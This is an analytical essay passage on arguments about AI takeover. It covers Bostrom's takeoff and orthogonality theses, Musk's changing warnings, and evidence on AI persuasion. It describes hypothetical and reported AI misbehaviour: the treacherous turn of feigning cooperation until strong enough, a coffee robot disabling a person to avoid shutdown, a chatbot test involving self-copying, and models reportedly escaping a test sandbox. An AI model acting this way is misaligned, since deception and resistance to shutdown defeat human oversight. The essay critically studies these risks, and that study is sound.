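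*Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's reasoning about takeoff into ten steps. It identifies the most controversial as the assumption that extra effort when a system is around human level will either cause explosive growth by itself or soon bring the system to the crossover. More effort does not always help much. For example, public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress in the technology hardly changed in response.

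Another objection in the same discussion is that Bostrom's easy gains can be made only once, and developers would probably use them up before their systems reached human level. For example, a machine that could read extremely fast would probably have read the internet by then. The development of language models supports this objection. Developers trained them on a large part of the public web, using thousands of chips, while the models were still much less capable than people at most kinds of work. The main remaining reason to expect a sudden rise is that AI systems contribute to AI research, and the size of that contribution has to be measured.

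The writer Kevin Kelly raised a different objection, that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. If a tenth of a research project's time goes to experiments that cannot be sped up, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. The share is much larger for drug trials but may be much smaller for software research, so AI research might be among the fields this objection affects least.

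### A lead that nobody can close

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Bostrom thought that the first project to complete a fast takeoff would probably gain this advantage. If a project goes from ordinary to superintelligent in a week, a rival three months behind cannot catch up. In a takeoff that lasts decades, rivals can copy ideas, hire away staff and buy the same equipment.

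In the worked example, two projects follow the same curve a year apart. Under exponential growth at 10 per cent a year, the leader is always about 10.5 per cent ahead, which is hardly enough to take control of the world. If the difficulty of further improvement quadruples with each doubling of capability, the lead shrinks to about 3.5 per cent by year ten. If the difficulty halves with each doubling, the leader is twice as capable as its rival at year nine and eleven times as capable at year 9.9. Bostrom's fear of a single dominant machine therefore depends heavily on the kind of growth that makes a takeoff fast.

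Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found the same idea among people who expect a race between states. They expect the first country to automate AI research to keep extending its lead and use it to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. Amadori and colleagues describe the progress as exponential and say that any gap could only grow. If two countries were on the same exponential curve, the absolute gap between them would grow but the ratio would not, so the argument needs either faster growth or some way for the leader to hold its rivals back.

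Bostrom worries that the machine itself might hold the advantage, whereas people who believe in such a race usually assume that the winning country will control its machine. The machine would need some way to act in the world to gain that advantage, by hacking computers, earning money or persuading people to work for it. Premise 4 (that the party that falls behind loses control) therefore does not follow from intelligence alone.

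### Any goal, and what most goals have in common

Two years before the book, Bostrom had argued against relying on intelligence to make an all-powerful machine kind, and therefore no threat. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A machine could be superb at planning and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

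Bostrom argued that even if a sufficiently intelligent machine discovered that such a life is pointless or wrong, it might not care. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Most people would call this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he prefers. That skill would make a machine powerful, so it is the one that matters for predicting what the machine would do.

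Bostrom presented the thesis as a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that engineers will build a machine with a strange goal, or that they could easily give it any goal they liked. He added that it would probably be easier to build a machine that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That looks somewhat less obvious now than it did in 2012, because language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, but the change is smaller than it may appear because a system can describe those values accurately without acting on them.

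Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* says that certain intermediate aims would help a system achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. This develops the argument by Omohundro that Hawking cited on Reddit. Bostrom discussed five such aims:

- staying in existence, because a system that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal
- keeping its present goal, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one
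- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file. A machine could protect itself in the same unemotional way.

Modest goals may not remove the problem. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips can finish them and still raise the probability that it counted correctly, first by checking again and then by building better instruments. If acquiring resources has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring them. But even a small penalty for each additional check would make it stop.

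Bostrom listed other exceptions. A program with many copies might have no reason to protect any one of them, as long as the others kept its goal. A system surrounded by equally powerful rivals might gain more from keeping agreements than from grabbing resources. The thesis therefore supports a prediction about many systems in many situations, but it is strongest for a machine with no serious rivals and weakest for the limited systems that engineers build first.

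### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argued that testing a machine before its release might not reveal its goals. This argument is the best-known part of the book, and a page at Manchester University in Indiana reprints it as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagined decades in which smarter systems are safer. Better navigation software causes fewer crashes, and more accurate drones kill fewer bystanders, so the public and the industry learn to trust smarter systems. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, and they release it because it behaves better and better.

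The lesson fails because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A machine with the wrong goals that understands its position has a reason to cooperate while people can still shut it down. Once it is strong enough to prevent that, it has no reason to keep cooperating. Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*.

A machine could turn dangerous without having planned to from the start. Bostrom described one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the best method available to it is to do good work, which satisfies everyone. Eventually it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, and it was not pretending earlier.

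If this can happen, passing a test is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their machine is dangerous. If a dangerous machine would behave well enough to pass their test 99 per cent of the time, and a safe machine would always pass, a pass lowers the probability of danger only to 49.7 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the machine conceals its goals almost perfectly. A machine is unlikely to learn to do this all at once, and less capable systems would presumably try, do it badly and get caught. Engineers would then have warning, examples to study and perhaps years to improve their tests. But in a fast takeoff, a machine might go from clumsy to skilled deception in an afternoon. The treacherous turn is therefore a much stronger argument for solving control in advance if takeoff is fast, and the evidence for a fast takeoff was the weaker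 part of the book.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Many AI researchers rejected an earlier step in the argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it never needed to evolve. Intelligence does not create a drive for domination, they wrote, "any more than horns do". According to Business Insider, LeCun later told the Financial Times that intelligence and the drive to dominate are not linked even among people, and gave Albert Einstein as a counterexample.

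The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar objection. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that the pessimists "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why very intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* he criticised the idea that intelligence is a magic, wish-granting potion that people, animals and machines possess in different amounts. This second complaint applies directly to Bostrom's equation, which treats intelligence as one quantity, although a system might improve very quickly at mathematics and hardly at all at running a factory.

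Pinker and Bostrom, however, both start from the premise that goals are separate from intelligence, which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concluded that there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be hostile, while Bostrom saw no reason to expect it to be benevolent either, and added that a machine with neither attitude could still have practical reasons to resist people. Seven years before LeCun made the same point, Bostrom accepted that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but he argued that it could still need to survive in order to do its job.

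Stuart Russell put the same point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee, in a world where a person might switch it off. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, the robot delivers the coffee 95 times in 100 when it leaves the person alone, and every time if it can disable the person first. Its best plan is therefore to disable the person, even though it has no instinct for survival and no wish for power.

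LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He is right that a safeguard can be simple in the coffee example. Disabling the person gains the robot a twentieth of a cup of coffee on average, so a penalty equal to a tenth of a cup is enough to prevent it. But the penalty covers only the act the engineer thought of. The robot might also lock the kitchen door, or take a route on which nobody can reach the switch. Russell and Bostrom doubt that people can foresee every such workaround for a machine that plans better than they do. LeCun expects engineers to notice problems and add safeguards as they go, as they do with other technology.

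So the disagreement is no longer really about whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate, since neither side believes that it does. They still disagree about whether engineers can correct mistakes in time, which depends on how fast takeoff is and how well a machine can hide its aims. They also disagree about how far future systems will resemble Russell's robot, which pursues one goal by any available means. (Competition among AI systems might also favour those that preserve themselves, but this would be a separate reason for concern.)

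The mathematician Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined other possible weaknesses. One is that objective moral truths might exist, as moral realists hold, and might motivate any mind able to grasp them. Another is that human beings, the most intelligent agents anyone has studied, do not have tidy final goals. He considered the criticisms far from conclusive but thought they called for caution about the theory's predictions. His assessment seems right, because the theory describes an ideal planner with a fixed goal, and how closely real AI systems approach that ideal is an empirical question.

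Tests on chatbots have not settled the question. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it a company email saying that the company no longer shared this aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The researchers' material also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do". When the magazine's reporter asked him about this, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it needed to survive.

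Hinton's answer is more defensible than his original remark because it relies on Bostrom's practical reason rather than a human-like wish. The test is poor evidence for the wish, since the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the escape route. It is somewhat relevant to the practical reason, but would be more persuasive if a system had found its own way to avoid shutdown while doing an ordinary job.

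### The cost of never building it

Bostrom never argued that people should give up on superintelligence, and since 2014 he has written more about what they would lose without it. In a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if people never developed advanced AI. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he assumed that the transition to superintelligence had gone well and asked what could give life purpose once machines did every useful task better than people.

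In his most detailed statement, the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Responding to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

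Bostrom first compared launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it gives a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing even at a "non-zero" risk of human extinction, which greatly understates the 97 per cent threshold.

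The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people an average of 60 more years to live instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three. Bostrom recognised that the choice is also unrealistic, because people could wait and make the technology safer first.

He therefore calculated how long they should wait. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The delay that gives the longest expected life is

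t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. In plain terms, another year of waiting is worth it as long as the risk falls by more than people lose through ordinary deaths in the meantime.

If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best delay depends on how fast research reduces it. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current value each year, the formula gives a delay of about 9.4 years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, and the remaining risk is about 3 per cent. If the risk falls by just 1 per cent of its value each year, the best delay is zero. Under the model, people should then launch immediately and accept an even chance that everyone dies, because more people would die during the wait than the lower risk would save. Many readers will take this last result as a reason to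 doubt the model.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separated the time before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expected safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

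This is hard to reconcile with the book. A pause of several months after the system exists is possible only if takeoff is not fast and people can keep the system contained while they study it. The paper also models safety testing by setting a system's probability of failing each test equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance of failing. But a machine capable of a treacherous turn would pass the tests. Bostrom may have good reasons to be more optimistic about testing than he was in 2014, but if the book was right about deception, researchers would learn much less from the pause than they do in the model.

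*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people who are alive now. The book ended by naming the reduction of existential risk as humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which also counts people not yet born. An early launch looks much worse from that view, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay would harm only those who die waiting. Bostrom had shown in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He left this analysis for later work, and in a note introducing the forum version of the paper he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently his, says that he would not endorse its point of view all things considered. It would therefore be a mistake to read the paper as a retraction of the book.

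However, Bostrom has become more cautious about pauses. He listed more than a dozen ways one could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later calls for a pause, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ended.

Bostrom preferred a pause in which the leading developer stops by itself and uses up its lead on safety work, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimated that the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months. That would cover the shortest pauses in his model, and anything longer would require competitors or governments to agree.

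## Musk's warnings and how they have changed

Elon Musk's reasons for thinking AI dangerous were the least original of the three men's, but he was the most active in trying to do something about it. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (Leaf, 2017) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't work out" in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. Musk asked for national and perhaps international regulatory oversight.

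Oversight was a remedy for premise 5 (that safeguards will not be ready in time). Over the next twelve years, Musk tried or backed a rival laboratory, a link between brains and computers, a pause in AI development, his own AI company and a system of review by competitors.

### OpenAI and Neuralink

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. He traces the decision to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, reports Musk as saying that Page accused him of discriminating by species because Musk wanted humanity to survive the arrival of superior machine minds. Google had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers, and Musk wanted a counterweight.

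A second laboratory makes it less likely that one company will control the most powerful AI, but it does not make the AI itself easier to control. It may make control harder, because two laboratories in a race have less time for safety work than one that is far ahead. Musk, who left OpenAI in 2018, now thinks something like this happened.

His next remedy addressed premise 3 (that people cannot improve at a comparable pace). He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains directly to computers. He argued that people already extend their minds with phones and computers, but that the connection is slow because they have to type. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 15 minutes to enter 600 words, which the computer can send around the world in under a second. With a fast enough link, people might become part of a superintelligence instead of having to compete with it. By 2018 he was saying,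 in Axios' *Elon Musk*, that humans must merge with machines.

A faster link between a person and a machine speeds up their communication but not the person's thinking. Suppose an AI system reaches a decision in a second and the person connected to it needs a minute to judge it. If the system waits for approval, the pair is hardly faster than the person alone and will lose to systems that do not wait. If it does not wait, the person is only watching. A faster link would therefore help most while machines and people think at roughly similar speeds, and least when machines think much faster, which is the situation that worried Musk. The remedy is also late by his own timetable. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and its early users were paralysed people who used it to move a cursor.

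### From a pause to a company of his own

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he did so because he thought artificial general intelligence was "inevitable" and wanted a hand in how it developed, and because he disliked the prospect of a "unipolar" future in which one company had a monopoly. He had given the second reason for OpenAI too.

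Musk also had a theory that xAI's systems could be made safe by making them curious and truth-seeking. He explained it most fully to his biographer Walter Isaacson, in a podcast interview recorded in August 2026. In the Chinese version, which 虎嗅网 published as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that developers who force a model to accept two contradictory statements will drive it into a kind of schizophrenia. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it could obey both by delivering the crew dead.

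Musk's HAL example does not support his remedy very well. In his telling, HAL was given two badly chosen goals and found a way to achieve both that nobody wanted. A machine with only true beliefs could do the same, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to knowledge as much as to skill. Curiosity is not obviously safer, since scientists often harm the mice they are curious about. Musk hopes that a curious AI would prefer to watch people flourish and settle other planets. It might, but it might also learn what it wanted to know from a few thousand people and have no further reason to protect the rest.

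### The Economist interview

Musk described his present position on 20 July 2026 to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he guessed that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When she asked about human control in ten years' time, he said he thought it "unlikely". He added that it would be vanity to imagine he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. Instead, he said, people can try to give it good values, so that it cares about them.

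Musk still believes premise 4 (that the party that falls behind loses control), but he no longer thinks that losing control must be a disaster. He now thinks the most likely result is "amazing abundance", with so many goods that money will not matter by 2036. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once been terrified of rapid AI self-improvement and had said that people would be pet Labradors at best, he answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

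She also asked him about his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that robots would wipe out humanity. He said only that the risk was "not zero". When she pressed him, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe, and when she asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of blowing up, he said that people could only try to make the bad outcome less likely. He neither repeated nor withdrew the estimate, so some summaries of the interview are wrong to report it as his current figure.

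Musk gave two reasons for not trying to stop. He saw no way to halt the momentum of AI and robots, and he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought abundance was the most likely outcome. The second reason is incomplete, because there could still be a large chance of catastrophe even if abundance is the most likely outcome. Someone who accepts that chance has to explain why a few years of delay would not reduce it. Bostrom at least did this calculation in 2026, though his inputs are doubtful.

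The interview did contain one practical proposal. Musk had discussed it with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had just published a plan for an industry regulator. It works like this:

- The heads of the leading laboratories hold a call every week or two about safety and security.
- Before a laboratory releases a much more capable model, its competitors get a week or two to test it, without receiving the model itself.
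- If they find a serious danger and the developer does nothing about it, they tell the government, which can restrict the release.

Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part and said that only the American and Chinese governments had the power to act on a warning. He compared the arrangement to the way the film industry rates its own films. He wanted it to start immediately, since even six months was "a long time".

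In 2014 Musk had wanted government oversight, but now he wanted the government to act last. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge cannot tell whether a model is safe, while competitors can, and "can keep each other honest". As a recent example, he said Amazon had noticed the security risks of Anthropic's model Mythos and called the White House.

Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, because delaying a rival's model helps their own. If they all depend on one another's approval, they may become lenient instead. A week of testing also would not reveal much about a machine that behaved well in order to pass.

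A review before release also comes too late for accidents during internal testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that Musk spoke just before OpenAI disclosed such an accident. During an internal test, its models had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the main American laboratories already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum but do not share unreleased models, and that xAI was not a member.

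### After July

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Musk posted his support, as the Beijing newspaper 北京日报 reported in *人类可能会失去对人工智能的控制？* (2026). This seems to conflict with Musk's statement that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", but the two are compatible if he thinks that companies can slow AI down together but that nobody can stop it alone. Posting support takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that he would accept a slower pace at his own company. Musk recorded the Isaacson interview, in which he said again that no individual could halt the race, on 6 August, before Amodei's essay. It was therefore not a retreat from his support for a slowdown, although it came out afterwards, on 20 October.

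At the start of December he appeared on a podcast from the American magazine Tablet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), reports that he again put the risk of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity at more than zero. In 2014 he had written on Twitter that people were increasingly likely to be just a boot loader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. On the podcast he refused to see them that way. He argued that civilisation should keep people as a backup, because they have shown that they can keep going on Earth, while nobody knows whether a digital superintelligence can. That gives a prudent machine a reason to preserve some people, but the reason would weaken with every year that the machine ran without trouble.

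### People and chimpanzees

Musk's favourite comparison is with chimpanzees. He told The Economist that it is hard to imagine people being in charge if AI exceeds them by far more than they exceed chimpanzees.

The comparison with chimpanzees does show that a party can lose control of its future to a more capable one without a war and without understanding how it lost. Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives and are stronger than people for their size, yet their survival in the wild now depends largely on what people decide about forests and hunting. A moderate biological difference was enough to give people this power, but only after they had used it to build up language, tools and large societies. One unarmed person in a forest does not control the chimpanzees there.

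*马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that Musk told Isaacson people could hardly control digital intelligence if its total reached a million times that of biological intelligence. But the "sum" of intelligence that Musk forecasts does not measure how capable the best programs are or whether they act together, and control would depend on both. A million chimpanzees cannot do an engineer's work, and a huge total might likewise consist of billions of separate programs, each about as capable as an office worker and each doing a different firm's accounts.

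Musk has also changed the lesson he draws from comparing people with other primates. In 2018 he told Axios that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, which was why so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remained. He later told Isaacson that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people, just as people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. The earlier version is closer to the facts. Chimpanzees are endangered, mostly because people wanted their land and meat, which puts them in much the same position as the ants in Hawking's analogy.

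The obvious objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that chimpanzees did not design us. People design AI, so they can choose what it will want, test it for a year before releasing it, keep a switch that turns it off, and rewrite it. This puts them in a much better position than chimpanzees were in with early humans. Musk makes the point himself about Tesla's humanoid robot, saying "To Optimus, we are the gods" in IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026).

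Developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards and then test the result, rather than writing its goals line by line. They can therefore shape its behaviour without knowing exactly what they have produced. Natural selection shaped people in a similar way, by favouring whatever spread their genes, yet people invented contraception. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead and inspect what they make, though how much this helps depends on how well they can use those abilities. The comparison with evolution therefore describes what might happen if people have already failed to build a machine whose goals match their own, but it cannot show that they will fail.

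### Super persuasion

On 19 October 2026 Musk posted that many people would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. "One-shotted" is a video game term for being defeated by a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he offered no evidence and named no system that could do it. Persuasion matters to premise 4 because a machine that can persuade its operators does not need to defeat them in any other way.

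Better evidence had appeared in June, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The models included Grok 4.20, from Musk's company.

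| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Among people who were opposed at first, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human groups. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers who knew the charity well raised the average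 gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Musk's post makes the AI's lead seem more mysterious than it is. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims are accurate. But that number cannot be the whole explanation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters, on the paper's figures, made fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive.

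If the advantage comes mostly from volume, there may be little more to gain from it. At 294 words a reply, six or seven replies gave a participant about 1,900 words to read, which takes most people around eight of the fourteen minutes. A system could not send much more without losing the reader's attention. To become "super persuasive", it would have to find better arguments or know its reader better, and the experiments do not show how much more persuasive that could make it.

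The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. So AI already persuades strangers in text better than experts do, but nobody in these experiments was overwhelmed. AI persuasion remains dangerous because people who talk to an AI every day might have the effect renewed before it fades, and because a machine trying to escape control might need to persuade only one person a single time.

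### His forecasts

Musk dates his forecasts, which makes them easier to check than most. In April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and smarter than all humans within five years. Morris (2024) notes in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk had previously given 2029 for full artificial general intelligence.

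| When he said it | Forecast | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | 2029 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | People probably no longer in control | 2036 | Not yet due |

Musk's own later statement is the best evidence against the first forecast. In July 2026, seven months after the deadline, he told The Economist that AI was better than at least 90 per cent of professional software engineers, and that he expected it to improve until no human could compete, as in chess. By that estimate, up to a tenth of engineers were still ahead of AI in a field where it is unusually strong.

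The date in Musk's longer forecast has also moved. It was five years away in both 2024 and 2026, if "smarter than all humans" and "the sum of human intelligence" mean roughly the same thing. Morris lists similar delays with self-driving Teslas, a Mars flight once promised for 2024 and the Cybertruck, which arrived more than two years late. Because Musk did eventually deliver the Cybertruck, his record is better evidence that his dates are too early than that his predictions will never come true. A sensible reader would add several years to his dates and take the direction of his predictions fairly seriously.

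### Does he say what suits his business?

Several journalists have accused Musk of adopting beliefs that suit his companies. In *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, The Economist wrote that his choice to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests". Morris observed that Musk's forecasts are most often premature when he has something to sell, and that he was seeking billions for xAI a year after signing the pause letter. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) accused him of putting speed before safety. Earlier in the week that xAI launched Grok 4, which Musk called the smartest AI in the world, an existing version of Grok had posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted most of the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech.

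Musk told The Economist that he long declined to build AI himself, and that he created OpenAI only as a counterweight to Google. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader, so by his account his efforts unintentionally sped up AI. He saw his remaining choice as being sad about it or "join[ing] the club". He told Isaacson that a participant, unlike a spectator, can at least try to steer the technology.

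The charge does not show that his views are false. He gave his first warnings before he had an AI company to promote, and critics could find a motive for almost anything he says, since alarm makes a product sound powerful and optimism makes it sound safe. It is more useful to look at what he would have given up under his own proposals. The 2023 pause would have held back OpenAI while he had no model of his own on the market. Review by competitors would give xAI early access to the models of companies he admits are ahead. That doesn't make either proposal bad, but they don't show that he would give anything up. If he justifies taking part by his influence over safety, Grok's safety is the right test of that justification, and the July 2025 episode counts against him.

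His claim that nobody can stop AI deserves more suspicion than his motives. Musk probably couldn't stop it alone, and the head of every other leading laboratory could say the same. Minton Beddoes put the number of such people at about five. If each carries on because the others will, their shared belief is a large part of why progress is hard to stop. Musk can reply that Chinese companies would continue anyway, and he thinks they have a good chance of taking the lead. But he also proposed that Chinese and American companies test one another's models, which would be pointless if he thought they could not agree on anything.

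## The case that there is ample time

If superintelligence is a century away, it hardly matters whether Musk is right that nobody can stop AI today. Many people answered the warnings of 2014 by saying that there was plenty of time, but they did not all mean the same thing. Four claims are easy to run together:

- Superintelligence is very distant.
- Superintelligence is impossible.
- It will arrive gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes.
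- Work on controlling it is wasted if people do it too early.

If superintelligence is impossible, premise 1 (that AI can exceed people in general ability) is false and the rest of the argument fails. If superintelligence is far off, or will arrive gradually, premise 5 (that safeguards will not be ready in time) is less likely to be true. Neither of these claims implies the other, since a sudden takeoff could happen in 2150 and a gradual one could have begun already. The claim that preparing now is wasted work is compatible with almost any date. Its defenders think people cannot usefully prepare for a superintelligent machine without knowing how it will work, and should wait until they know more.

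### The first replies to Hawking

Rollo Carpenter, whose optimism the BBC set against Hawking's warning, thought engineers were a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI, but he expected them to get there within a few decades. He believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time", which could still mean losing control in 2060. He also said nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them, and that he was betting on a good result. So he disagreed with Hawking about the odds, but he gave no reason to think people would have time to correct a mistake.

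Imperial College London responded to the interview with a video in which Murray Shanahan, one of its professors, introduced the subject of AI. In the college's notice, Royston Ingram described him as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". But Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity*, published the following year, treats superintelligence as a real possibility and discusses its risks at length.

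Ahlstrom, the science editor of The Irish Times, went much further in *Stephen Hawking’s warning on end of the human race is wrong*, calling computers "inherently stupid" and creativity "the preserve of the human mind". His evidence was that a chess program cannot do a calculator's job, and that software for guessing people's preferences cannot play chess. That was a fair description of most programs in 2014, but a single language model can now attempt all three tasks. Amadori and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o3 matched the 175th best of 150,000 competitive programmers, and that another OpenAI model came second in the world finals of a programming contest in 2025. People can still argue about whether this is creativity, but the narrowness Ahlstrom cited as evidence has largely gone.

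### Could a computer ever do it?

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, made a more serious case for impossibility in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He agreed with Hawking that runaway progress would eventually follow if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, but he gave three arguments that no program could.

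The philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese Room to argue that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers so good that they take him for a fluent speaker. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer does only what the man does.

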